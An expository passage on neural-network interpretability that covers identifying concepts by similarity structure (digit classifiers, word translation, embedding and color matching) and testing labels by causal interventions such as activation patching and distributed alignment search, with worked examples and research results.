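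## Identifying concepts by their pattern of similarities

Relations that either hold or don't, such as "is the opposite of", often leave several labelings that fit equally well. Similarities between directions come in degrees, and their pattern rarely stays the same when labels are swapped. For example, a network might represent "stormy" and "rainy" as close to each other and both as far from "sunny", with "stormy" slightly farther. If no other concept has the same pattern of similarities as "stormy", the pattern identifies it.

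### Opposites and graded similarity

The usual measure of similarity between two directions is their cosine,

cos(φ, ψ) = φᵀψ / (‖φ‖ ‖ψ‖),

which is −1 for exact opposites. The four weather directions have only two different cosines, −1 between opposites and 0 between all other pairs. The cosines therefore can't distinguish the eight labelings that satisfy "hot opposes cold" and "wet opposes dry".

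If another network represents hot and wet at 70 degrees instead of 90, the cosine is 0.34 for hot and wet and for cold and dry, and −0.34 for hot and dry and for cold and wet. Swapping only hot and cold would change these values, so that labeling no longer fits. Four of the eight labelings still fit. If we add a third pair of opposites, such as sunny and cloudy, only two labelings of the six directions fit, provided that the cosines between the three pairs are nonzero and all differ in absolute value.

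Further pairs can't reduce this number to one, because swapping every concept with its opposite at the same time leaves all the cosines unchanged (cos(−φ, −ψ) = cos(φ, ψ)). So a researcher who treats "true" and "false" as exact opposites can't tell them apart by similarities if the set also contains the exact opposite of every other concept in it. Similarity matching is better suited to concepts such as digits, colors and animals, which don't come in exact opposites.

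### Matching three directions

The matching procedure needs a reference network whose labels are known:

1. Compute the cosine between every two labeled directions in the reference network and put the results in a matrix G_ref.
2. Compute the same matrix, G_test, for the unlabeled directions of the new network.
3. Reorder the rows and columns of G_test in every possible way.
4. For each order, compute the Frobenius distance to G_ref, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the entries.
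5. Give the new directions the labels that belong to the order with the smallest distance.

Suppose the cosines in the reference network are 0.8 for rainy and stormy, −0.2 for rainy and sunny, and −0.6 for stormy and sunny. The new network has three unlabeled directions, a, b and c, with cosines of −0.5 for a and b, 0.7 for a and c, and −0.1 for b and c. There are six ways to assign the three names to these directions.

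| a | b | c | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| stormy | sunny | rainy | 0.24 |
| rainy | sunny | stormy | 0.84 |
| sunny | stormy | rainy | 1.81 |
| sunny | rainy | stormy | 2.28 |
| rainy | stormy | sunny | 2.35 |
| stormy | rainy | sunny | 2.60 |

In the first row, each of the three cosines differs from its reference value by 0.1. Each cosine appears twice in the matrix, so the distance is √(6 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.24. The next best labeling swaps rainy and stormy. If these two concepts had the same cosine with sunny in the reference network, the two labelings would have equal distances, and the procedure couldn't distinguish them.

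A researcher can check how distinctive a reference is by comparing it with its own reorderings. The closest reordering here swaps rainy and stormy and is 0.80 from the reference. If a network's matrix, in the correct order, is less than half that distance (0.40) from the reference, the triangle inequality guarantees that matching gives the right answer. Measuring this distance for other networks with known labels can indicate whether new ones are likely to be that close.

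### Lässig's digit classifiers

Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, applied this procedure to small networks that classify MNIST images of handwritten digits. Each network had 784 inputs (one per pixel), two hidden layers of 50 neurons and ten output neurons (one per digit). The 50 weights leading to an output neuron give its direction. Lässig shuffled the ten output neurons and tried to identify each neuron's digit from the cosines between these directions.

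Lässig averaged the cosine matrices of five networks with known labels to make a reference, then compared each of ten test networks with it in all 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. Some networks were trained with dropout, which turns off a random 20% of the hidden neurons at each training step. Others were trained without it, and a control group had random weights.

A second method used a learned decoder, a transformer that predicted one neuron's digit from the cosine matrix. Lässig trained it on 800 networks of each kind and tested it on 200 others.

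| Method | Dropout | No dropout | Untrained | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching to the reference | 100% | 38.3% | 12.0% | 10% |
| Learned decoder | about 75% | about 25% | about 10% | 10% |

The trained networks classified digits almost equally well with and without dropout, so good performance on a task doesn't show that similarities can identify a network's concepts. Lässig plotted the distances for one network of each kind. In the dropout network, the correct order was clearly closer to the reference than any other, while in the other network many wrong orders were nearly as close. Lässig suggests that dropout makes the output neurons for similar digits rely on shared features, which gives each digit a more distinctive place among the others, but did not test this explanation.

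The decoder may have scored lower than matching because it labels only one neuron at a time. Matching assigns each digit to exactly one neuron, so evidence about one neuron helps to label the rest. The decoder's accuracy dropped substantially when it received only the similarities between the neuron it was labeling and the other nine, without the similarities among those nine.

Lässig also repeated the matching with two to ten of the output neurons from the dropout networks. With two, accuracy was 50%, which is chance, because the matrix contains a single cosine and swapping the neurons doesn't change it. With all ten, accuracy was 100%. Lässig emphasizes that the ratio of accuracy to chance rose steadily from 1 to 10, but this exaggerates the trend. Chance accuracy with k neurons is 1/k, so even for a perfect method the ratio would rise from 2 to 10. The increase in accuracy from 50% to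 100% is better evidence that additional concepts can reduce ambiguity. In the theories of opposites, by contrast, each new pair multiplied the number of labelings.

The matching also worked well between networks with different hidden layers, such as one layer of 100 neurons and two layers of 25. But ten test networks is a small sample. A method that fails on 10% of networks would still get all ten right about 35% of the time.

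In a second experiment, Lässig shuffled the 784 inputs and trained the decoder to predict how far each pixel was from the center of the image. The predictions explained 84% of the variance for networks without dropout and 70% for networks with it, the reverse of the earlier ranking. Lässig doesn't know why. The distance from the center also gives much less information than a full position, because at least four pixels share each distance. Even a perfect prediction would not distinguish left from right or top from bottom.

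### Ambiguity as conditional entropy

Lässig defines the ambiguity of a representation as the conditional entropy H(I|R), where I is the interpretation and R is the representation:

H(I|R) = −Σ_r p(r) Σ_i p(i|r) log₂ p(i|r).

This is the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the interpretation once we know the representation. For one output neuron with ten equally likely digits, the uncertainty starts at log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. It falls to 0 if the similarities always determine the digit.

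The experiments measure accuracy, not probabilities, so Lässig uses Fano's inequality to convert one into the other. If a method is right with probability A and there are K possible classes, the remaining uncertainty is at most

h(1 − A) + (1 − A) log₂(K − 1),

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The first term is the uncertainty about whether the answer is right. The second is the uncertainty about which of the other K − 1 classes is correct if the answer is wrong. For the networks without dropout, A = 0.383 and K = 10:

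h(0.617) + 0.617 × log₂ 9 = 0.960 + 1.956 = 2.916 bits.

Lässig's ambiguity reduction score is the share of the original uncertainty that the method removes, which is at least

1 − 2.916 / 3.322 = 0.122.

The score is 1 for the networks with dropout and 0.001 for the untrained ones.

0.122 is a lower bound because it assumes the worst case, in which a wrong answer gives no information about which of the other nine digits is correct. If each digit were confused with only one other, such as 4 with 9, the second term would disappear. At most 0.960 bits would then remain, and the score would be at least 0.71. Reporting which digits the method confuses would therefore be more informative than reporting accuracy alone.

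The score also measures accuracy for one neuron at a time. A complete labeling of ten neurons starts with log₂ 10! = 21.8 bits of ambiguity, and we can't use single-neuron accuracy to calculate how much of it remains, because the errors depend on each other. If the method gives one neuron the wrong digit, it must also give a wrong digit to at least one other.

### The reference supplies the labels

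Lässig concludes that in the dropout networks, relational structure alone completely determines what each neuron represents. The experiment supports the weaker conclusion that matching finds which neuron in a new network corresponds to the reference neuron labeled "7". The labels come from the five reference networks, where Lässig already knew what each output neuron represented. If someone had swapped the labels "3" and "8" in all five reference networks, matching would have carried the error over to every test network, and the distances would have been the same.

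Lässig considers the objection that the method relies on an external decoder, much as a file needs a program that can read it, and replies that a file format is an arbitrary convention, whereas these decoders find patterns already in the networks. The patterns are indeed in the networks, since they recur across independently trained networks and are absent from untrained ones. But they don't include the word "seven" or any link to the shape of a 7.

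The paper also acknowledges that it measures H(I|R, C), where the context C includes the fact that the network is an image classifier, what data it learned from and what the decoder should predict. Lässig argues that a decoder could infer such context from structure too. A classifier used the output weights to identify whether a network had learned digits or the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, with 99.8% accuracy for dropout networks and 84.3% for the others. But this classifier had also learned from labeled networks and chose between only two options. A decoder that covered every kind of network would need an equally broad collection of labeled examples.

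Transferring labels is still useful because a team that has carefully labeled the directions in one network could apply those labels to retrained versions without repeating the work. The team would first have to test the method on networks with known labels, given the difference between 100% and 38%.

### Word translation without a dictionary

In Lässig's experiment, the reference and test networks had learned the same task from the same data. Researchers have also tried to match systems that differ more, without examples of which items correspond. An early application was translation using word embeddings, which give each word a vector so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. If the words of two languages have the same pattern of similarities, a program could use it to find translations without a dictionary.

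Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tested a leading method of the time. It learns a linear map from one language's word vectors to another's, while a second network is trained to distinguish the mapped vectors from real ones. It then refines the map using pairs of words that are each other's nearest neighbors. The researchers compared this method with a simpler one that starts from words spelled the same in both languages. The table shows how often the nearest word was a correct translation, on 1,500 test pairs per language pair.

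| Languages | No known pairs | Identically spelled words as pairs |
|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.9% | 82.6% |
| English–Polish | 46.8% | 52.6% |
| English–Hungarian | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| English–Turkish | 32.7% | 39.2% |
| English–Greek | 0.1% | 43.0% |
| English–Finnish | 0.1% | 28.0% |
| English–Estonian | 0.0% | 31.5% |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.6% | 24.4% |

The method failed for English and Finnish, even with a much larger collection of Finnish text, but worked for Estonian and Finnish, which are similar languages. Across the eight language pairs, accuracy correlated strongly (0.89) with how similar the two languages' networks of neighboring words were. Even for English and Spanish, these networks had exactly the same shape in only one of ten samples of common nouns.

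The similarities also depended on how the researchers made the vectors. Matching accuracy for English and Spanish fell to almost zero when the texts came from different fields, such as parliamentary debates and medicine, or when each language used a different embedding algorithm. The meanings of the words hadn't changed, so a failed match doesn't show that two systems represent different concepts.

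A match can fail because the correct labeling isn't the best fit, or because the search doesn't find the best fit. When Søgaard and colleagues varied the random seed for Estonian, Finnish and Greek, about one run in ten did as well as Turkish, so the search was at least part of the problem. In *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2020) similarly attributed failures on pairs such as English and Japanese to starting points that were too poor for the refinement steps to improve, and they proposed a way to find better ones.

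### Matching embedding models and images

More recent embedding models represent whole texts, and their similarities seem to agree more closely. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a translator between pairs of such models. It saw a million vectors from each model, but the two sets came from different texts, so it had no examples of matching pairs. Its training had four main goals:

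- Translated vectors should be hard to tell from the other model's real ones.
- A vector encoded and then decoded in its own space should come back unchanged.
- Translating a vector to the other space and back should return the original.
- The similarities between translated vectors should match those in the other model.

Jha and colleagues then translated the vectors of 65,536 new texts, in batches of 8,192. For each translated vector, they checked whether the nearest of the other model's 8,192 vectors for the same batch belonged to the same text. For models built on different base networks, it did for 82 to 100% of the texts, compared with 0% without translation. Most models with the same base network already matched without translation. In a test on one pair of models, removing either the goal about similarities or the goal about translating back and forth reduced accuracy from 91% to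 0%.

If a model had an exact symmetry, meaning that certain vectors could be swapped without changing any of its similarities, a translator that made the swap would meet these goals equally well. The high accuracies therefore suggest that these embedding spaces have few symmetries on ordinary text. But Jha and colleagues trained each translator from several starting points and kept the best, so a single run could do worse. For medical records, which differ greatly from the training texts, accuracy between models with different base networks was 1 to 60%. Accuracy ranged from 0 to 72% for CLIP, a model trained on both images and text. With only 10,000 vectors from one of the two models, accuracy was 1%.

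In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) averaged an image model's vectors for many pictures of each class, such as cats or airplanes, and a language model's vectors for several descriptions of the same class. They then looked for the pairing of image classes with names that best preserved the similarities between classes. With ten classes, they could check every pairing. Most of the image models matched more classes correctly than the 10% expected by chance. The best results in their main comparison were 80% on the image set CIFAR-10 and 100% on CINIC-10, both with DINOv2, an image model trained without text.

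In the same study, accuracy depended heavily on the search program. With ten classes, two programs that always found the best fit paired every class correctly, while a faster approximate program paired only 38% correctly. Checking every pairing is impossible for larger sets, since 20 classes can be paired in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. The researchers' own program could find the best fit, and prove it was the best, for up to 40 classes.

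Accuracy fell as the number of classes grew, even though Schnaus and colleagues had selected sets of classes whose similarities agreed well between the two models. That selection requires knowing the correct pairs, so someone without labels couldn't repeat it. Schnaus and colleagues expect matching to fail for concepts such as "freedom of speech", which appear in text but not in pictures, and they name symmetry as another source of ambiguity.

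In a more realistic test, the researchers let a program sort the CIFAR-10 images into ten clusters and matched the clusters to the ten class names. This classified up to 51.1% of the images correctly. No one had labeled the images or paired them with words, so the labels came entirely from language. But the researchers still provided the list of ten names, and the method would have assigned different names if they had provided a different list.

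### Matching 93 colors

Optimal transport allows matches that are partial instead of all or nothing. Let D_ij be the dissimilarity of items i and j in one system, D′_kl the dissimilarity of items k and l in the other, and Γ_ik the share of item i that the method assigns to item k. The Gromov–Wasserstein method looks for the shares that minimize

Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl,

where the sum runs over all i, j, k and l. If each item goes entirely to one other item, this is the squared distance from the three-direction example, up to a constant factor.

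In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) used this method to compare people with two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They had collected ratings of how similar pairs of colors look from 426 people with typical color vision, covering 93 colors. The models rated the similarity of the same colors from their numerical codes. The researchers also calculated distances between the colors in RGB and LAB, two standard color coordinate systems. For each comparison, they ran the search 500 times and kept the result with the smallest distance, a choice that doesn't require knowing the correct matches.

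| Compared with human ratings | Correlation of the ratings | Colors matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Chance | – | 1.1% |

LAB's correlation with the human ratings was almost as high as GPT-4's, but the method matched very few of its colors correctly. When the method mismatched GPT-3.5's colors, it mostly chose similar ones. The correlation assumes that we already know which color is which, and it can be high when two systems agree only on broad groups. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* describes a similar result for materials, where people's visual judgments and verbal descriptions agreed on coarse categories but not on individual items. A high correlation between two similarity matrices is therefore not enough to justify transferring labels for individual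 concepts.

Lewis found that defining red and the experience of red together is ambiguous, because any other color and its experience fit the definitions equally well. *Is my "red" your "red"?* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025) matched 93 colors between groups of people with typical color vision using only their similarity ratings. Adding graded similarities to Lewis's definitions would thus exclude most of the alternatives. According to the University of Tokyo, the researchers have not yet tried matching colors between individual people.

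Bosten and Franklin (2025) doubt that such matches reveal anything about experience. They raise this doubt in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, a response to a different study that compared children's and adults' color ratings. They also argue that noisier ratings from the younger children could explain the differences that study found.

### Whether similarity structure fixes content

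Matching compares patterns, but someone who labels a direction claims that it represents something. Some philosophers connect the two through structural correspondence, a way of pairing internal states with external things so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. They hold that this correspondence is at least part of what gives the states their content. In strong versions of this view, it is the only source of content, while moderate versions include others, such as correlations between a state and what it represents.

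For language models, the dispute is about whether a system trained only on text can represent anything beyond text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that it can't. They imagined an octopus that listens in on telegraph messages between two islands and learns to continue them convincingly. They claimed that the octopus can't know what "coconut" means because it has never encountered one. Anders Søgaard, who worked on the word-translation study, replied that structural correspondences between a model's states and the world could connect words to what they refer to.

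Williams (2025) argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that text-only models can represent the world, but that structural correspondence alone isn't enough to show that they do. Such correspondences are so common, as Newman's objection implies, that a theory relying only on them would make almost everything a representation of almost everything else. Williams argues that the system must also use the correspondence, and divides this requirement into two conditions.

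The first condition is that later processing must depend on the relations among the internal states. Williams borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which slight differences in color between neurons happen to mirror something in the environment. Nothing in the brain responds to the neurons' colors, so these differences represent nothing. The system's success must also depend on how closely the relations among its states match relations in the world. Distances between states in a frog's brain might by chance mirror distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

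The cosines in Lässig's experiment may not meet the first condition. Suppose two output neurons have the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0. If we add (3, 3) to both, the weights become (4, 3) and (3, 4), and the cosine rises to 0.96. Both neurons' outputs change by the same amount on every image, so the network still chooses the same digit. Its choice doesn't depend on the cosines themselves. A defender could reply that the choice does depend on the differences between the weights, and could measure similarity after subtracting the average of the weights, which removes the effect of the added vector. But until someone shows that the network uses the similarities, they may identify the neuron for 7 without making it represent 7.

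A language model's activations may also correspond to the world simply because they represent how people use words. Researchers have found that the activations for color words partly mirror the similarities between the colors themselves. People's use of words like "turquoise" and "navy" mirrors these similarities too, so the model may represent only that use. If the two structures are nearly the same, similarity matching can't show which label is right, "turquoise" or "how people use the word *turquoise*".

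Williams proposes testing such rival interpretations on cases where they differ. For example, text might mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital. Researchers could change the activations to fit either the real capitals or the word patterns more closely and see which change improves the model's performance. What counts as better performance depends on how the model was trained. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and most people hadn't heard. "Warsaw" would still be a good answer for a model trained only to predict text, but it would be wrong for a model that human raters had also trained to be accurate.

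## Testing labelings by intervention

Similarities can identify a direction that the network never uses. To test whether the network uses it, a researcher can change the activation along that direction and observe the output. If the direction represents negation, this change should turn a language model's verdict on "Paris is in France" from true to false, because negating a sentence reverses its truth value. It shouldn't change which city the model identifies as the sentence's subject.

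Causal clauses like this can narrow down a labeling, just as the sunburn clause did. Of the four weather directions, only (1, 1) makes "sunscreen" more likely relative to "coat" when we add it to the activation. The clause "more heat favors sunscreen over coats" therefore leaves (1, 1) as the only candidate for "hot".

### Swapping a value between two inputs

Consider a circuit with two exclusive-or gates that decides whether sentences such as "It is false that Paris is not in France" are true. It has three inputs:

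- f is 1 if the core claim, "Paris is in France", is true.
- a is 1 if the sentence contains "not".
- b is 1 if the sentence begins with "It is false that".

The first gate computes n, the exclusive-or of a and b, which is 1 if the sentence as a whole denies its core claim. The second gate computes the sentence's truth value t, the exclusive-or of f and n.

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, runs the circuit on one input, the base, but gives one variable the value it has on a second input, the source. Suppose the base is "Paris is in France" (f = 1, n = 0) and the source is "Rome is not in Spain" (f = 0, n = 1). Both sentences are true. If we run the circuit on the base but set n to 1, its value on the source, then t becomes 0, so the output should be "false".

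To test whether a direction φ in a network represents n, a researcher makes the same swap there. If φ has length 1, and h_b and h_s are the activations on the base and the source, the new activation is

h_b + (φᵀh_s − φᵀh_b) φ.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the circuit's. With eight inputs, there are 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of base and source. The table gives this accuracy for three directions that a network might contain.

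| What the direction carries | Output after the swap | Matches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| n, and later layers use it | the base's core claim combined with the source's n | 64 of 64 | 100% |
| n, but later layers ignore it | the base's original answer | 32 of 64 | 50% |
| the final answer, t | the source's answer | 32 of 64 | 50% |

The first two directions have the same readings on every input, so probes, written descriptions and definitions based on readings can't distinguish them, but the swap can. An unused direction scores 50% here, not zero, so an accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline.

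The score also can't show which end of φ means "negated". Replacing φ with −φ leaves the formula for the new activation unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. In this example we can tell from the first gate, because we know which sentences contain "not" or "It is false that". If we could also reinterpret the gates, we could let n = 1 mean "affirmed" and adjust both gates to match, and every swap would give the same result.

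### Distributed alignment search

Early tests of this kind swapped whole neurons, which can miss a distributed representation. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the example of a small network that computes "x₁ and x₂". Its two hidden neurons rotate the inputs by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

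The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. Suppose a researcher tests whether the first neuron represents x₁ by running the network on the base (0, 1) with the first neuron set to its value on the source (1, 1). If the neuron represents x₁, the output should be "true", because x₁ = 1 in the source and x₂ = 1 in the base. But the first neuron's value from the source is 0.60 and the second neuron's value from the base is 0.94, so the total is 1.54 and the output is "false".

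This is the only one of the 16 possible swaps that fails, so the wrong alignment still has an accuracy of 94%. (Always answering "false" would score 75%.) If the researcher first rotates the activations back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates equal x₁ and x₂, and all 16 swaps succeed.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues propose, learns such a rotation:

1. Write down an algorithm for the task, and choose one of its variables and a layer of the network.
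2. Choose how many dimensions the variable should occupy, and start with a random rotation R of the layer's activations.
3. Pick a base and a source, and use the algorithm to calculate the correct output after the swap.
4. Make the swap in the network. Rotate both activations, replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotate back.
5. Use gradient descent to adjust R so that the correct output becomes more likely. The network's own weights stay fixed.
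6. After many such pairs, measure the accuracy on new ones.

If D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each swapped coordinate and a 0 for each of the others, the activation after step 4 is

Rᵀ[(I − D)Rh_b + DRh_s].

The number of dimensions is also a choice. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes training separately with several sizes and keeping the best result. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size during training.

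Geiger and colleagues found perfect alignments in two tasks, but the networks represented the variables quite differently. In the first task, a small network received four items and had to decide whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" had the same truth value. DAS found subspaces for the two equalities with 100% accuracy, and these subspaces did not break down into representations of the individual items.

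In the second task, a language model judged whether one sentence implied another when the two differed by a single word. DAS again reached 100%, this time for a variable that records whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". Further analysis showed that the subspace contained separate representations of the two words rather than of the relation between them, so "the identities of the two words" was a more accurate label than "entailment". The swaps couldn't distinguish the two labels because copying both words also copies the relation between them.

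### Every explanation of a small network

In a network with only a few neurons, a researcher can list every possible explanation and test each one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. Their main example was a network that computed exclusive-or perfectly, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

Méloux and colleagues searched in two ways, the first of which began with the network's parts. They listed all its circuits, meaning subnetworks that connect the inputs to the output, and kept the "perfect" ones, which still computed exclusive-or when everything else was removed. For each perfect circuit, they looked for every way to read its neurons as logic gates, such as "and" or "neither", that was consistent with the neurons' activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations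 each, or 45,543 in total.

The second search began with algorithms, namely the 56 formulas for exclusive-or that use "and", "or" and "not" and are shallow enough to fit the network. In this example, the researchers tested two of them by matching their intermediate gates to every possible group of neurons and measuring the interchange intervention accuracy. They found 159 perfect minimal mappings ("minimal" excludes mappings nested inside others), including some for each algorithm. If all 159 were equally likely, the ambiguity would be 7.3 bits, compared with 15.5 bits for the first search.

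These counts leave out swaps of 0 and 1 when reading a neuron as a gate. The researchers considered such swaps trivial and always assigned 1 to the larger range of activations. That is reasonable for counting mechanisms, but when the two values are "true" and "false", a monitor has to determine which is which. Including the swaps would multiply the number of interpretations by 2 for each intermediate neuron.

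Many of the interpretations that were counted differ very little. An appendix lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit from another exclusive-or network. One of the circuit's neurons is a "not both" gate with a cutoff at −0.003 and a "neither" gate with a cutoff at 0.321, which is a real difference in labeling. But the 24 interpretations fall into six groups of four, and those within a group assign the same values to every neuron on all four possible inputs. They disagree only about combinations of values that no input produces. Replacing one neuron's activation with its activation on a different input can produce some of these combinations, so interventions could rule out interpretations that ordinary inputs can't.

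The algorithm-based search, which did use interventions, excluded most candidates for that network. Only four of the 56 formulas had a perfect mapping, with 12 mappings in total. Two of the four are also nearly the same explanation:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

not [(A and B) or not (A or B)]

The second uses the same neurons as the first but swaps 0 and 1 in each. By contrast, the first search found 59 circuits and 114,230 interpretations in this network.

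Méloux and colleagues repeated both searches while varying the network and its training:

- **Size.** As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-based search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-based one. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the researchers skipped the densest circuits to save computation.
- **Number of tasks.** When a network with three neurons per layer learned several gates at once, there were significantly fewer explanations per gate. The decline continued up to four gates, after which it was no longer significant. The researchers had expected such a decline because a network with more to compute has less spare capacity.
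- **Training.** Training to a much lower error reduced the number of algorithms only modestly. Adding noise to the inputs nearly halved the number of circuits but more than doubled the total number of interpretations.

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

These networks are tiny, and nobody can run an exhaustive search on a language model. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why. The results with several tasks suggest one possible reason it might, since language models learn a great many tasks, but that experiment used at most six gates.

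### When the alignment map is unrestricted

DAS looks for a rotation, but the idea of alignment doesn't require one. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a general version with any learnable, invertible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, the test excludes almost nothing. Their theorem has five assumptions:

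1. The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output results from at least one activation.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the correct answer to every input.

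Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it, for all swaps between real inputs.

In the negation circuit, for example, the map gives each sentence's activation two new coordinates, the value of n and a serial number for the sentence. This is possible because no two sentences share an activation. Swapping n = 1 into "Paris is in France" produces a pair of coordinates that no sentence has, so the map can translate the pair back into any unused activation. We choose one for which the network outputs "false". Doing this for every pair gives an accuracy of 100%, whether or not the network represents negation, because the map computes the effect of negation and the network only supplies an activation for each answer.

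This result is the causal counterpart of the zero-loss probes for arbitrary features. As with those probes, the theorem shows only that a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training finds one. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm's single variable recorded the order of the names. They tested four sizes of Pythia, and only the two larger models had learned the task.

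With a flexible nonlinear map, the accuracy was nearly perfect even for untrained models with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover these models because they fail the fifth assumption. With a linear map, the accuracy on the largest model stayed close to the model's own performance throughout training and approached 100% only at the end.

The linear restriction also restored differences between layers. In a small network that compared pairs of items, as in the first task of Geiger and colleagues, linear maps no longer aligned the equalities well in the third layer. Nonlinear maps aligned them almost perfectly in every layer, so they did not show where the network used these variables.

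A linear map has less freedom than a nonlinear one because the same matrix has to work for every input, so it can't send individual activations to chosen places. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the network itself, so they may contribute some of the computation. Using only linear maps risks missing nonlinear variables, while allowing nonlinear maps risks finding variables everywhere. The researchers call this choice the non-linear representation dilemma.

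Testing on new inputs helps to some extent. The nonlinear maps generalized to new sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with new names, which suggests that they had partly memorized the names. A convincing test therefore needs inputs that differ in kind from the training examples.

### Misleading subspaces

Interventions on linear subspaces can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that swapping activations along a single direction can change the output as expected even when the network doesn't normally use that direction to carry the concept.

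Suppose a layer has two neurons, and later layers read only the second. The layer's activation is (2, 0) on input A and (−2, 0) on input B. The first neuron distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but it is 0 on both inputs. Makelov and colleagues call the first kind of direction disconnected and the second kind dormant.

Now swap along the direction halfway between them, φ = (1, 1)/√2. Its reading is √2 on A and −√2 on B. Putting A's reading into B gives

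(−2, 0) + 2√2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 2).

The second neuron is now 2, a value it doesn't have on either input. The opposite swap gives (0, −2). If later layers produce A's answer when this neuron is positive and B's when it is negative, both swaps succeed. A researcher might conclude that φ carries the difference between A and B, although this layer normally has the same effect on the output for both inputs.

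Makelov and colleagues found this effect in a language model on the task with two names. DAS found a direction that seemed to encode the names' positions, but the direction was in a layer that, according to earlier work, contributed almost nothing to the task. They argue that such directions are likely to exist in many layers. They also found the effect in factual recall, where it may explain why researchers can change a fact by editing weights that don't seem to store it.

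We can detect the problem in the example by removing the part of φ that doesn't affect later layers. This leaves the direction (0, 1). Both inputs have a value of 0 along it, so swapping along it changes nothing. If a direction really carries the concept, swapping along what remains after this step should still change the output. Makelov and colleagues also give a positive example, a direction in the residual stream that encodes the positions of the names and passed further tests of how the model uses it. They consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion.

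In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and others argued, according to Sutter and colleagues, that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a subspace and that they depend on how one defines causality. This has some merit, because we can also describe the two-neuron layer as having two directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), that both carry the concept and whose effects on the output cancel. Under that description, the swap changes a real representation and leaves its counterpart unchanged. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this alternative but find it implausible that so many layers would contain pairs that cancel exactly.

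According to Méloux and colleagues, another part of the reply is that researchers can still use explanations from DAS to predict and control the model. But the label "carries the position of the names" also implies something about how the model behaves without intervention, and that implication is wrong in the two-neuron example.

### One task, thousands of analyses

Even with one model and one task, the explanation can depend on researchers' choices about the analysis. Mahale (2026) measured this in *Explanation Multiplicity*, using GPT-2 small and the task with two names. The motivation was the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Such documentation is of little use if two competent analysts would submit contradictory accounts.

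Mahale combined seven choices, taking every option from a published implementation:

- how to estimate which connections matter
- how to disable a connection
- which altered text to take replacement activations from
- how to score a circuit
- the threshold that determines its size
- the wording of the prompts
- the random sample of prompts

Of the 15,840 combinations that could run, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers contribute most and how large the circuit is. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs of circuits. The most common statement, given for 41% of the circuits, attributed the behavior to a large circuit mainly in the early layers. The next most common, given for 28%, attributed it to a small circuit mainly in the late layers.

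| Conditions | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| all choices vary | 73.2% |
| same scoring method | 59.4% |
| same circuit size, with statements about layers only | 27.1% |
| random circuits, same size, with statements about layers only | 38.2% |

Much of the disagreement thus came from circuit size. The discovered circuits were more consistent than random ones of the same size, but still very different from each other. For the median pair, only 4% of the connections in either circuit were in both. They also behaved differently, since two circuits got the same examples right hardly more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

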